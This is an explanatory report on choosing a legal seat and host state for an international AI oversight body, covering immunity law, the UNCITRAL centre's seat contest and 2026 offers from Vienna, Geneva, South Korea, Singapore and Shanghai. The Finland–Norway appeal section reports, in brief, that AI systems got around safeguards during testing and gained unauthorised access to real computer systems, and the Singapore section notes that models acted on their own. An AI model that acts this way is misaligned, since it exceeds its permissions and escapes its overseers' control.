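# Where to seat an international AI oversight body: host states, legal domicile and independence from any one national authority

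## What a legal seat does to an international body

An international body rents offices, pays staff, holds bank accounts and keeps files on the territory of a state whose police, judges and tax officials have power there. The body's seat is the place where it exists in law, which may differ from where its staff work. The host state is the state where it has its seat or its main offices. An oversight body sets requirements for others, checks whether they meet them, or both. Choosing its host is delicate because the companies it checks may be the host's own.

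Most oversight of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) belongs to single governments, or to the European Union acting as one. The EU's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The United States relies on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*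 (December 2026).

Governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's can read what these arrangements publish, but they cannot direct them and must trust that American or European industrial policy does not influence the findings. They might place more trust in a body that several states run together, but only if it does not come under the host state's control.

### Personality, headquarters agreements and immunity

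Legal personality is the capacity to own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. A company gets it under the law of one state, while a body that states create by treaty gets it from the treaty, under international law. In 1949, after a UN mediator was murdered in Jerusalem, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the United Nations had international personality and could bring a claim in its own name, even against a state that was not a member. Local law must also recognise a body before it can, for example, open a bank account, so the UN Charter obliges every member to give the UN legal capacity in that member's territory.

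A headquarters agreement is a treaty between a body and its host state that sets out the body's rights and protections there. It typically covers who may enter the premises, which taxes the body is exempt from, how staff and visiting delegates enter the country, and how disputes are handled. Such agreements can take a long time. In France, parliament has to approve them, so a 2022 ordinance allows the government to protect a new body by decree in the meantime. France (2025) pointed this out when it offered Paris as the seat of a new legal advice centre, discussed below.

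The most important provision in the agreement is usually immunity, which protects the body from a state's courts, searches and seizures. The standard wording comes from two conventions, one of 1946 for the UN itself and one of 1947 for its specialised agencies. Immunity is usually functional, meaning that the body gets only the protection its work requires. Its officials are immune for what they do in their jobs but not for, say, a private debt, and the body can waive the protection. The body must still obey local law, but immunity prevents local courts from enforcing that law against it. Immunity binds only the states that have granted it, so staff may not be protected when they travel elsewhere.

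### Four ways to set up a body

States can found a treaty organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, with its own legal personality, a governing council and immunity in every member state. This form gives the firmest protection from any one state's courts, but it is slow to set up because governments must negotiate a treaty and then ratify it. They must also agree on matters they would rather leave vague, including the seat.

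A quicker route is to make the new body part of an existing organisation. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries as one of its subsidiary organs. The same resolution extended the 1946 convention to the bank, according to *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System*, a background paper from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. The bank therefore had immunities from the start and could use the UN's rules for hiring, purchasing and audit, but it is also subject to the UN's politics.

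A private-law body is a company, association or foundation formed under one state's ordinary law, even if it works worldwide. Founders can register one in weeks, without a treaty, and companies can join it as full members. ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names, is a non-profit corporation in California. Such a body normally has no immunity, and its host state decides which privileges, if any, to grant it.

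The lightest arrangement is a committee with a hosted secretariat. Officials from several states meet and agree on standards, while another organisation employs and houses the few people who serve the committee. Because the committee has no legal personality, it cannot sign a lease, employ an inspector or hold a company's secrets under a contract of its own. There is also very little for anyone to sue or seize. The committee depends on its members to turn its standards into national law.

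### How a state presses a body

States have several means of leaning on a body, and only some of them belong to the host.

- Courts and company law. Anyone with a grievance can sue a private-law body at its seat. A judge there can freeze its accounts, order it to hand over documents or put someone else in charge of it, and the legislature can rewrite the statute under which it exists. Immunity blocks most of this for a treaty organisation, as long as local judges read the immunity broadly.
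- Visas. The host decides who crosses its border. It can keep out a delegate or an inspector, and a visa that arrives a week after the meeting works as well as a refusal.
- Sanctions and export controls. Sanctions forbid people and firms under a state's jurisdiction to deal with a named person or body. Banks and software suppliers elsewhere often comply as well, because they need that state's market or currency. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, which is awkward for any laboratory with an international staff.
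- Money. Member states can pay late or leave. A host that pays for the building holds an extra lever: the Technology Bank runs mainly on support from its host, Türkiye, which also provides its premises in Gebze.
- Premises and data. Somebody supplies the electricity, the network and the police at the gate. If the body keeps its files on rented servers, a court may send its order to the server company and never trouble the body at all.

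No location puts an international body beyond the reach of every government. Almost all usable land is in some state's territory. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a satellite to the state that registered it. Staff have passports, families and mortgages in their own countries, which can give those governments leverage over them. Spreading offices across several states weakens each state's hold on the body but lets more governments interrupt part of its work.

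Protection against one kind of pressure also tends to expose a body to another. A treaty organisation is safe from most lawsuits but usually depends on contributions from states, which can withhold them. A private foundation can live on fees and donations without government money, but a single judge can obstruct its work for years. It is therefore useful to ask which pressures the body could survive at a proposed seat, and for how long.

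### Who bears the cost of immunity

Immunity protects an international body from governments by preventing anyone from suing it, including people it has wronged. Two judgments show how far this immunity can extend.

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British contractors who worked for years through outside firms at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. When the work ended in 1990, they sued the agency in the local labour court, arguing that German law on temporary staff had made them its employees. The agency invoked its immunity, and the German courts declined to hear the claim. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the right to a court. The judges reasoned that immunity serves a legitimate purpose because it keeps individual governments from interfering in an organisation's work. But they also considered whether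 the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, which they treated as a material factor. The Court thought they did, because the agency had its own appeals board and the men could perhaps have claimed against the firms that supplied them.

That reasoning gives a European host a motive to ask what remedies a body offers before granting it immunity. In 2003 a Belgian appeal court refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because it thought the organisation's internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court let the UN keep its immunity against claims by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other forum.

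In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private business, was not absolutely immune from suit. The IFC had lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had damaged their air, land and water, and they sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. The IFC's internal watchdog had already criticised its supervision of the project. Lower courts held the IFC absolutely immune. A 1945 statute gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1976 plaintiffs have been able to sue them over commercial activity in the United States. The Supreme Court held that "same immunity" means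 the immunity foreign governments have today.

The villagers lost anyway, in 2020 and again on appeal in 2021, because the courts found that the conduct central to their case had taken place in India. The case still matters to anyone designing a new body, because the IFC lost some of its protection when judges in the host state reinterpreted a host-state law, even though it had not moved and its member states had not amended its charter. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founding treaty can specify a different level of immunity, so the drafters have some control over how well a new body is protected.

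### A seat left blank: the investment-dispute centre

Governments have begun to offer cities, including Vienna, as seats for AI bodies, but the fullest public record of states currently choosing a seat comes from investment law. Many investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to arbitration, and poor countries often struggle to pay for a defence. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has therefore drafted a statute for an Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution, which would train officials, advise governments and represent them in cases. The centre would serve states rather than oversee anyone, so a host would have less reason to pressure it than to pressure an AI inspectorate. However, it would hold confidential papers in disputes worth large sums, and some of the investors in those disputes might come from the host country.

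The Commission adopted the statute in principle in July 2024 without choosing a location for the headquarters. Under article 9, the centre "shall be headquartered in [to be determined]". The same article provides for a host agreement and allows the centre's Governing Committee, on which every member is represented, to move the headquarters temporarily or permanently if exceptional circumstances make the existing location unsuitable.

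States then argued about how to fill the gap, starting with eight factors and dropping one, the number of investment claims in a region. UNCITRAL's *The location of the headquarters of the Advisory Centre and regional offices* groups the rest under six headings: support from the host, including money, premises and a legal framework; a stable environment; accessibility and affordability; geographic distribution, which favours a developing country; appeal to qualified staff; and closeness to other organisations. States could not agree how much weight to give each factor and settled for a "holistic approach", since no city was likely to do well on every one.

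Independence from the host is not on the list. It is covered only indirectly, through the host agreement and the promise of stability, and elsewhere in the statute, where article 3 requires the centre to be free from undue outside influence, "including from its donors". UNCITRAL went into more detail on some points in the call for bids. It asked governments for multi-year figures and any ceilings on their support, the time they would need to conclude a host agreement, and details of currency conversion, visas and cybersecurity. Those questions cover nearly every way a host could influence the centre, though UNCITRAL framed them as matters of convenience.

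Eight governments had sent proposals by the autumn of 2025: Armenia, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, France, Ghana, Morocco and Thailand. Thailand emphasized money the most. Its cabinet had approved $5 million in seed funding over five years, plus about $300,000 a year in rent for offices in Bangkok's financial district. The bid also cited a 2018 law on immunities that covers visas and work permits. The Kingdom of Morocco's *Candidature du Royaume du Maroc pour l’accueil du siège principal* (2025) proposed Rabat and offered premises, the usual immunities and a guarantee of total independence. It also cited Moroccan laws on cybersecurity and personal data. France wanted only a regional office, for five to seven staff, at an estimated rent of 95,000 to 130,000 euros a year, and called Thailand's bid the best match for its own.

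Planners put the centre's budget at $4.5 million a year. Under a formula that the states discussed in Paris in December 2025, no member would have to pay more than 10 percent of that, or $450,000. Thailand's seed money and rent would together come to about $1.3 million a year for the first five years if it spreads the seed money evenly, nearly three times the largest compulsory contribution. The offer is generous and a new body with few members will find it hard to refuse, but accepting it would create the kind of dependence that article 3 warns about.

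The Paris meeting also showed that immunity can be disputed even for a body with modest powers. Some participants wanted the full 1946 convention to apply, while others thought it too broad and doubted, for example, that outside lawyers working for the centre would qualify as UN experts. UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) also records a concern that the centre's staff, acting for a state in a dispute, could unfairly have immunity while the investor's lawyers had none. The meeting recommended that the Governing Committee adopt a separate, more detailed set of rules. States outside the centre could also sign up to these rules, giving its staff some protection when they worked in those states.

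By May 2026 the contest for the Advisory Centre's headquarters had become linked to the question of regional offices. One candidate state, backed by another, proposed that the statute require offices in all five UN regional groups, at locations chosen from the existing bids. UNCITRAL's *Issues relating to the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) set out that text and a softer version, under which the committee would also consider the centre's general principles, including financial sustainability. The proposal has an obvious appeal, since a government that loses the headquarters might still get an office, but it is unclear whether a centre with $4.5 million a year could afford five or six locations.

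The compromise did not settle where the headquarters would be. When the Commission met in New York that summer, most candidates had in effect given up on hosting it, but Bangkok and Rabat were still competing, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers from ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre. The delegates took the location out of the text so that it would not delay the rest. UNCITRAL announced on July 13 that it had finalised the draft and would send it to the General Assembly, which on the earlier timetable could adopt it in December 2026. If the Assembly agrees, ICLRC reported, consultations will continue with the aim of recommending a headquarters in 2027.

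Two years of criteria, bids and presentations narrowed the field from eight candidates to two, but states did not choose between them. Leaving the host city blank let them settle the budget formula and much else while they disagreed about the city, but it also left the centre without a host to negotiate with. The Paris meeting responded with an interim secretariat of perhaps three people in the UN's trade law division in Vienna, costing about $400,000 a year and funded by voluntary contributions. The secretariat would prepare the host agreement and help bring the statute into force. For entry into force, the meeting recommended requiring at least 20 ratifications, including five from least developed countries, and enough promised contributions to cover the budget. A new AI body could also start with a few borrowed staff covered by another organisation's immunity, though a laboratory would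 need far more from a host than three officials drafting rules.

### What a testing body of thirty states would need

Suppose thirty states set up a body to test frontier models. It runs the models on its own computers and sends inspectors into companies' data centres. It holds material the companies badly want to protect, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unpublished test results and descriptions of security flaws. Some of the states distrust each other, and a few are home to the companies.

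An inspector from one member state might work at the headquarters in a second and fly to a data centre in a third to examine a model whose developer is based in a fourth. The headquarters agreement protects that inspector only in the second state. In the other member states, access and protection depend on the founding treaty, which has to oblige all thirty members to admit inspectors, respect their immunity and leave their papers alone. In a non-member state, they depend on whatever that state is willing to sign.

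Now suppose the developer goes to court in the host state to stop the body from publishing a bad result. If the body is a treaty organisation, the judge should dismiss the case. If it is a private foundation, the judge can hear it, forbid publication for months, and order the foundation to disclose its test methods to the company's lawyers. A committee would not be in the dock at all, but only because somebody else would have had to do the testing. Of the four arrangements, a treaty organisation or a unit of an existing one fits this job best. From its host it would need the following:

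- Recognition in local law from the first day, so that it can sign leases, employment contracts and confidentiality agreements with companies. Interim protection of the French kind would cover the wait for a full headquarters agreement.
- Immunity from lawsuits, searches and seizures, written into the treaty in its own terms. A clause that borrows whatever the host gives foreign governments can shrink in the way the IFC's did.
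- Protection for its data wherever they sit, binding on the companies that run its servers and cables as well as on the police. The host's intelligence services would have to be under the same prohibition, and this is probably the hardest promise to verify.
- Entry for staff, inspectors and delegates of all thirty nationalities within a fixed number of days, including those from states with which the host has quarrelled.
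- Standing export licences for chips, test software and model weights, in both directions, and permission for foreign staff to work with them. Without these the laboratory may be unable to send a model back to its owner.
- Bank accounts in more than one currency and freedom to move money abroad, with an exemption from the host's own sanctions for official payments.
- Reliable electricity and enough computing power to run the largest models, on terms that the host cannot change at short notice.
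- Immunity for official acts that extends to staff who are the host's own citizens, since they are the easiest to pressure.
- Acceptance of an outside tribunal for employees, and for companies whose secrets leak. *Waite and Kennedy* makes this prudent in Europe, and companies may refuse to hand over weights without it.
- A ceiling on the host's share of the budget, gifts of rent and equipment included.
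- A right to leave, along the lines of article 9, with time to remove or destroy the data and a second site ready to take over the work.

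## Vienna, Geneva and South Korea: the 2026 offers to host AI bodies

No government has offered to host a testing body with all of these protections. But in September 2026 a group of leaders asked for an international AI institution, and within weeks Austria proposed a centre in Vienna. South Korea and Switzerland also want to host international work on AI, though neither plan focuses on checking models.

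### The appeal from Finland and Norway

On September 21, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned that AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They called on companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make trusted evaluation available to countries in every region. They also called on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

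What such an institution needed from a host would depend on its work. It could write standards with a small secretariat and a meeting room. To call an emergency meeting, it would need early and reliable test results, which national institutes might provide. Verification is far more demanding because it involves examining models that companies keep secret, and the examiners would need the same protections as a testing body. The leaders did not choose among these roles or mention a city.

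Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed at the launch. They included leaders from Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. No leader signed from the United States or China, where the leading AI developers are based, or from Austria, South Korea or Switzerland. The number had grown to 33 leaders from 31 countries by October 23, according to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026).

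Finland and Norway then held an online leaders' meeting on October 28, involving 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) lists the agenda as cooperation on managing risks, trust in the safety of frontier models, and common rules. Afterwards the two hosts announced that experts from interested countries would continue the work, but they set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued two weeks later, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

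In Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He wanted the framework to include the whole world and argued that humanity needed international oversight to keep control of the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to pursue that deadline. In September, one candidate for the post called for states to regulate AI much like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The nuclear comparison helps Vienna's case because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has its headquarters there.

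### What Austria is offering

Austria's chancellor, Christian Stocker, wants an international AI centre in Vienna under the UN's umbrella. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible for digital policy, presented the idea at the online meeting. The centre could pool expertise for assessing models, developing standards and building confidence between states. In a speech on November 19, Pröll described it as a place where independent scientific findings would be brought together and international experts would examine what powerful systems can do, giving governments a common basis for their decisions. He suggested "AI for peace and development" as a possible theme.

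The Austrian government argues that Vienna is one of four UN headquarters, with New York, Geneva and Nairobi, and the only one in the EU. Austria has also leased the Vienna International Centre to UN bodies since 1979 for a symbolic rent of one schilling a year, about seven euro cents. Tenants contribute to its upkeep. *Internationales Zentrum Wien* (2026), a cabinet paper from the Bundeskanzleramt, the Austrian chancellery, describes a common fund for major repairs that Austria runs with the UN, the IAEA and two other organisations in the complex. An AI centre that moved in would find established arrangements for premises, but not for its computers.

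Austria names two models, both in Vienna: the IAEA and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The second is probably closer to what Austria could get. States adopted the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The signatories set up the commission anyway. It runs a global network of more than 300 monitoring facilities, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and sends the data to its member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

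An AI centre in Vienna could begin in a similar way, by testing models that companies or governments hand over voluntarily and leaving member states to judge the results. But it would depend on developers' consent much more than the CTBTO depends on the consent of a state that tests a bomb. A seismometer can detect an underground explosion in a country that refuses to cooperate, while no comparable instrument can detect remotely what an unreleased model on a company's own servers can do.

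Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern machine learning possible, met Stocker and Pröll in Vienna in late October and welcomed the proposal. He told them that "AI is developing faster than our ability to control it" and that no single state or company could manage the risks alone. His endorsement brings the plan attention and scientific credibility. However, he said he welcomed every serious effort at international cooperation on AI safety, so his support gives little reason to choose Vienna over another city.

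News.at reported that the UN had taken no decision on the plan and that Austria had published neither a cost nor a timetable. Three weeks later, the centre's tasks, funding and legal basis were still under discussion with the foreign ministry and international partners, according to *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), an APA-OTS press release on Pröll's speech. The General Assembly could create the centre by resolution, as it did the Technology Bank, but a resolution would not oblige companies to submit their models. A treaty could require states to impose that obligation, but it would bind only those that joined.

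Pröll's stated aims have also become more modest. In July he told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI now required a binding international framework, according to APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026). In September Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle?* (2026) reported that he favoured rules like those for nuclear weapons. As late as November 2, Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* (2026) described the government's goal as a global hub for AI regulation and security research. But in his November speech he said the centre was expressly not about new bans or additional regulation. More governments may accept that version, but it is not clear that it would amount to oversight. A centre that examines what models can do, but neither sets requirements nor checks whether models meet requirements set by others, is a research institute. Its findings could still matter a great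 deal if governments used them to decide which models to restrict.

Austria has several reasons for wanting the centre. The UN has been cutting costs under its UN80 reform programme, and Austria's foreign minister, president and chancellor met Guterres to press for a fair and balanced solution for Vienna as a UN location, according to another cabinet paper published by the Bundeskanzleramt. Frings (2026), in *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen*, linked the bid to Austria's seat on the UN Security Council. Gudrun Kugler, the human rights spokesperson of Stocker's party, called an independent UN centre an opportunity for Austria, according to APA-OTS's *Kugler* (2026). These motives are legitimate, and a host that badly wants a new organisation is likely to offer it good terms. The founders should get those terms into a headquarters agreement while Austria is still competing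 for the centre.

The opposition Greens like the idea of a centre in Vienna but object that the government has neglected its duties at home. EU law required member states to designate national authorities under the AI Act by August 2, 2025. Austria was more than a year late when Süleyman Zorba, the Greens' digital spokesperson, criticised Stocker's plan in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026). He argued that without an authority, nobody stops prohibited uses of AI or checks high-risk systems, and citizens do not know where to complain. He added that the government was introducing AI into its own administration with no independent body to check it.

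Zorba's criticism damages Austria's credibility more than it damages the plan. The Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises the most capable general-purpose models, so the missing Austrian office would not have tested them. But the delay suggests that Austria might also be late in passing any law the centre needs, for example to give it legal personality or protect its data.

In the same press release, Zorba complained that large data-centre projects are multiplying in Austria without a national strategy for where they should go, who should run them or where their electricity should come from. Pröll has since proposed a network of small, renewable-powered sites in different regions that would work together like one large data centre. That could suit universities and companies, but a laboratory testing the largest models may prefer one secure site under its own control, because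 every additional building and cable needs protection.

### Whether a host inside the EU is neutral

Austria has been militarily neutral since 1955, but since 1995 it has belonged to the EU, which regulates the AI companies the centre would examine.

A developer might hesitate to give the centre an unreleased model if it thought the EU's AI Office could learn of a dangerous flaw in the model and open a case. Austria can promise in a headquarters agreement that its police will not access the centre's files. The European Commission is a separate authority, so the founders would want the same promise from the EU. They would also have to decide whether staff on loan from the AI Office could work on a case that might lead to an EU fine.

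Chinese companies might also worry about Austria's position on TikTok. In his speech promoting the centre, Pröll also described an initiative with Germany to bring TikTok's European business into European ownership. TikTok belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese company that develops large AI models. Austria would therefore be asking ByteDance to trust a laboratory in Vienna while campaigning for the company to give up part of its business.

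Austria's treatment of unwelcome visitors is better evidence for Vienna. EU travel bans on Russian officials contain an exception for states with obligations as hosts of international organisations. In February 2023 Austria used this exception to admit sanctioned Russian lawmakers to a meeting of the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), despite protests from other governments. Two months earlier, Poland had refused entry to Russia's foreign minister for an OSCE meeting in Łódź. Both countries were bound by the same EU sanctions, so the individual host's choices matter.

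The nuclear precedent also helps Vienna's case. EU countries have their own nuclear inspectorate under the Euratom treaty, and the IAEA has worked beside it from Vienna without becoming a European agency. But the IAEA arrived decades before Austria joined the EU and had powerful backers from the beginning. A new AI centre would have to establish its independence, and the EU's role as an AI regulator would make this harder.

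An EU host therefore seems neutral enough for a centre that tests models by consent and publishes its findings, provided the Commission agrees in writing not to access the centre's files. If the results led directly to penalties, American and Chinese developers would have more reason to see a centre in Vienna as an arm of the EU. A seat outside the EU would deny it the influence that comes from hosting, but some suspicion would remain because European governments would still have votes and provide some of the money.

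### South Korea's Global AI Hub

South Korea has signed letters of intent with UN agencies to host a "Global AI Hub" and has begun planning a site and a budget. Letters of intent are usually not binding, and they do not create an organisation with its own legal personality. Each agency that sent staff to the hub would still answer to its own member states.

The hub would bring UN agencies' work on AI together in South Korea. These agencies can help countries use AI in fields such as health or development, and some can write voluntary standards, but none has the power to inspect an AI developer, and moving their staff there would not give them that power. As proposed, the hub would not be an oversight body, although it could later provide offices and technical support for one.

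South Korea won a similar contest in 2012, when its bid to host the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, beat five others, including one from Geneva. The fund moved to Songdo, a new district of Incheon, where South Korea provides its offices. Because the fund is not a UN agency, it has had to negotiate immunities country by country to protect its staff and money abroad. A Korean hub made up of existing UN agencies would largely avoid that problem, because South Korea and most other states already recognise the agencies' immunities.

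Another precedent is the Global Green Growth Institute in Seoul, which advises governments on environmentally sustainable growth. It began in 2010 as a foundation under Korean law and became a treaty organisation two years later, after enough governments had ratified an agreement. An AI body could likewise start work under local law, normally without immunity, while states prepare a treaty.

South Korea has an advantage over its rivals in hardware. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory used in AI chips, and the country's alliance with Washington helps it buy the processors. In January 2025 the Biden administration published export rules that would have given South Korea and 17 other partners almost unrestricted access to American AI chips, while limiting access for Austria and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rules in May 2025, before companies had to comply,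 but they show that a testing laboratory's supply of chips could depend on its host's relations with a third country.

South Korea's alliance with the United States could make it less acceptable to China as a host. The government also supports domestic companies that are building large models. The country's AI law has been in force since January 2026, although the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's penalties. If the hub held meetings open to every UN member state, South Korea would have to admit delegates from North Korea, with which it has never signed a peace treaty.

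### Geneva's claim

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. It will take place in Geneva in June 2027, about five months before Guterres's one-year deadline for governments to agree on a framework. The Swiss government will influence the agenda and the guest list, so it could put a proposal for a permanent body before the leaders. A summit does not create such a body by itself, and Geneva would still have to compete to host it.

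Geneva already has much of what a new organisation would need. It houses the UN's European headquarters and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, which has held an annual AI conference there since 2017. Most countries keep diplomatic missions in the city, so even a small government could attend meetings without opening another office. The UN's new dialogue on AI governance met there in July 2026.

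Swiss law is also well suited to hosting an AI body, because the Host State Act of 2007 lets the federal government conclude agreements on privileges and immunities without parliament approving each one. A state-owned foundation has helped international organisations build and rent offices since the 1960s, often with interest-free federal loans. This support makes Geneva more affordable, but the city is still expensive, and UN agencies under pressure to save money have been moving posts to cheaper places.

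In *A Politically Neutral Hub for Basic AI Research* (2019), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger, security researchers at ETH Zurich, proposed an international hub that would pursue AI for peaceful and inclusive ends. They were concerned about competition between states and the concentration of research in a few large companies. They thought Switzerland could host the hub because of its diplomatic reputation and strong universities. The obvious precedent is CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, which European states founded by treaty in 1954. In January 2024 the Swiss foreign ministry and the country's two federal institutes of technology took a smaller step, working with partners abroad to launch the International Computation and AI Network to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power.

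Those plans were for doing research and sharing its benefits. Scientists who run a joint laboratory can publish what they find, and a government that dislikes the results can leave. An overseer has to report unwelcome findings about companies that did not choose to work with it. CERN is good evidence that states can share expensive equipment on Swiss soil, but not that they would let inspectors based there see their companies' models.

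Switzerland's strongest argument for being chosen over Austria is that it is outside the EU and has no general AI law comparable to the AI Act. In February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to make most of the necessary legal changes sector by sector. A company could therefore give its model to a Geneva laboratory without placing the model in the territory of a regulator that might fine the company, though it would still have to follow EU rules when selling its products in the EU.

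Switzerland has not always been seen as neutral, even though it is outside the EU. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government adopted the EU's sanctions, and Russia stopped regarding Geneva as a neutral venue. That July, the UN had to call off a round of talks there on Syria's constitution because Russia objected to the location, although Swiss officials had not barred anyone from attending. A state can refuse to use a host it distrusts, however good the legal protections are, and an AI body that needed Russian or Chinese participation could face the same refusal.

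### Singapore's alternative: cooperate first

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the September appeal but wants governments to start with something smaller. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) quotes his call at the October meeting for a "practical and flexible approach". Small groups of interested countries from different regions would lead particular pieces of work and build on existing efforts. Some governments are also cooperating in pairs. Britain and Norway agreed in November to work together on AI security and international governance, among other subjects, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

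Wong mainly proposed a pilot for sharing reports of serious AI incidents. He argued that governments get most of their information about the safety of frontier models from the companies that make them. In July, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had acted on their own. Businesses and public agencies that use the models also see them fail, and Wong wants these users to report serious failures too, including near misses that harm nobody and fall outside existing reporting rules. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what each report should contain. They would then work out how to collect and exchange the reports securely, and consider a wider framework only after testing the system.

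Participation would be voluntary, and Wong said the exchange should respect security and commercial sensitivities. Finland and Norway did not say in their joint statement that the meeting had accepted the pilot, EconoTimes noted. Even so, a few governments could start the pilot without a treaty or a new headquarters, and they would learn which information companies and agencies were willing to share. But a voluntary scheme is likely to miss the incidents that people most want to hide. It also would not give anyone the right to examine a model before release, the first demand in the appeal Wong signed.

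Wong took the idea from aviation, where investigators study accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The comparison supports his case for learning from small failures and also shows why institutions matter. International rules on accident investigation come from a 1944 treaty and the Montreal-based UN aviation agency it created. Voluntary reporting within one country has also raised the problem of trust. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report safety problems, but many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which does not license pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing them, and the FAA pays for the system.

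An AI pilot would have to settle the same question of custody. Before exchanging the first report, governments would need to agree on who holds it and who may demand to see it. If Singapore held the files, companies and foreign agencies would want to know when its courts or ministries could see them. If each country kept its own files, a report sent from Canada to Kenya could lose the protection it had at home, and a failure that a company reported in confidence might come out in a foreign lawsuit. Participants could reduce the danger by removing names and technical details, but investigators may need those details to prevent the next incident.

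## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

China has a signed treaty for an AI organisation in Shanghai, while Austria is still discussing the legal basis for a centre in Vienna. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 26, 2025, at Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to CGTN (2026), the government announced in June 2026 that it was speeding up preparations. On July 16, 29 states signed the founding agreement.

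The negotiators of the investment-law centre wrote a statute without naming a host city. China named Shanghai at the start, and governments that disliked the choice could stay away. This was much faster, but it left the founders with no competing bid to use when they discussed terms with the host.

*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, puts the country's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025 and reports more than 6,200 AI companies. If WAICO ever examined models, many of the developers closest to its offices would be from its host country.

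### Signatures and ratifications

Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among the first to sign the agreement establishing the organization, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries were also among the first, according to *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Two weeks later, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed too, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). That brought the total to 37, and by November Chinese officials counted 38 founding members.

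A state that signs the agreement must also ratify it before it is bound or gets a vote, and WAICO comes into existence once three states have ratified. On November 6, 全国人民代表大会常务委员会 (2026), the standing committee of China's legislature, approved ratification. Russia's government accepted the agreement twelve days later, which has the same legal effect once Russia gives formal notice. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported that the Russian foreign ministry must send that notice to the Chinese government. China therefore seems to be the treaty's depositary, the party that keeps the original text and records who has joined. The job is clerical, but the UN does it for many treaties.

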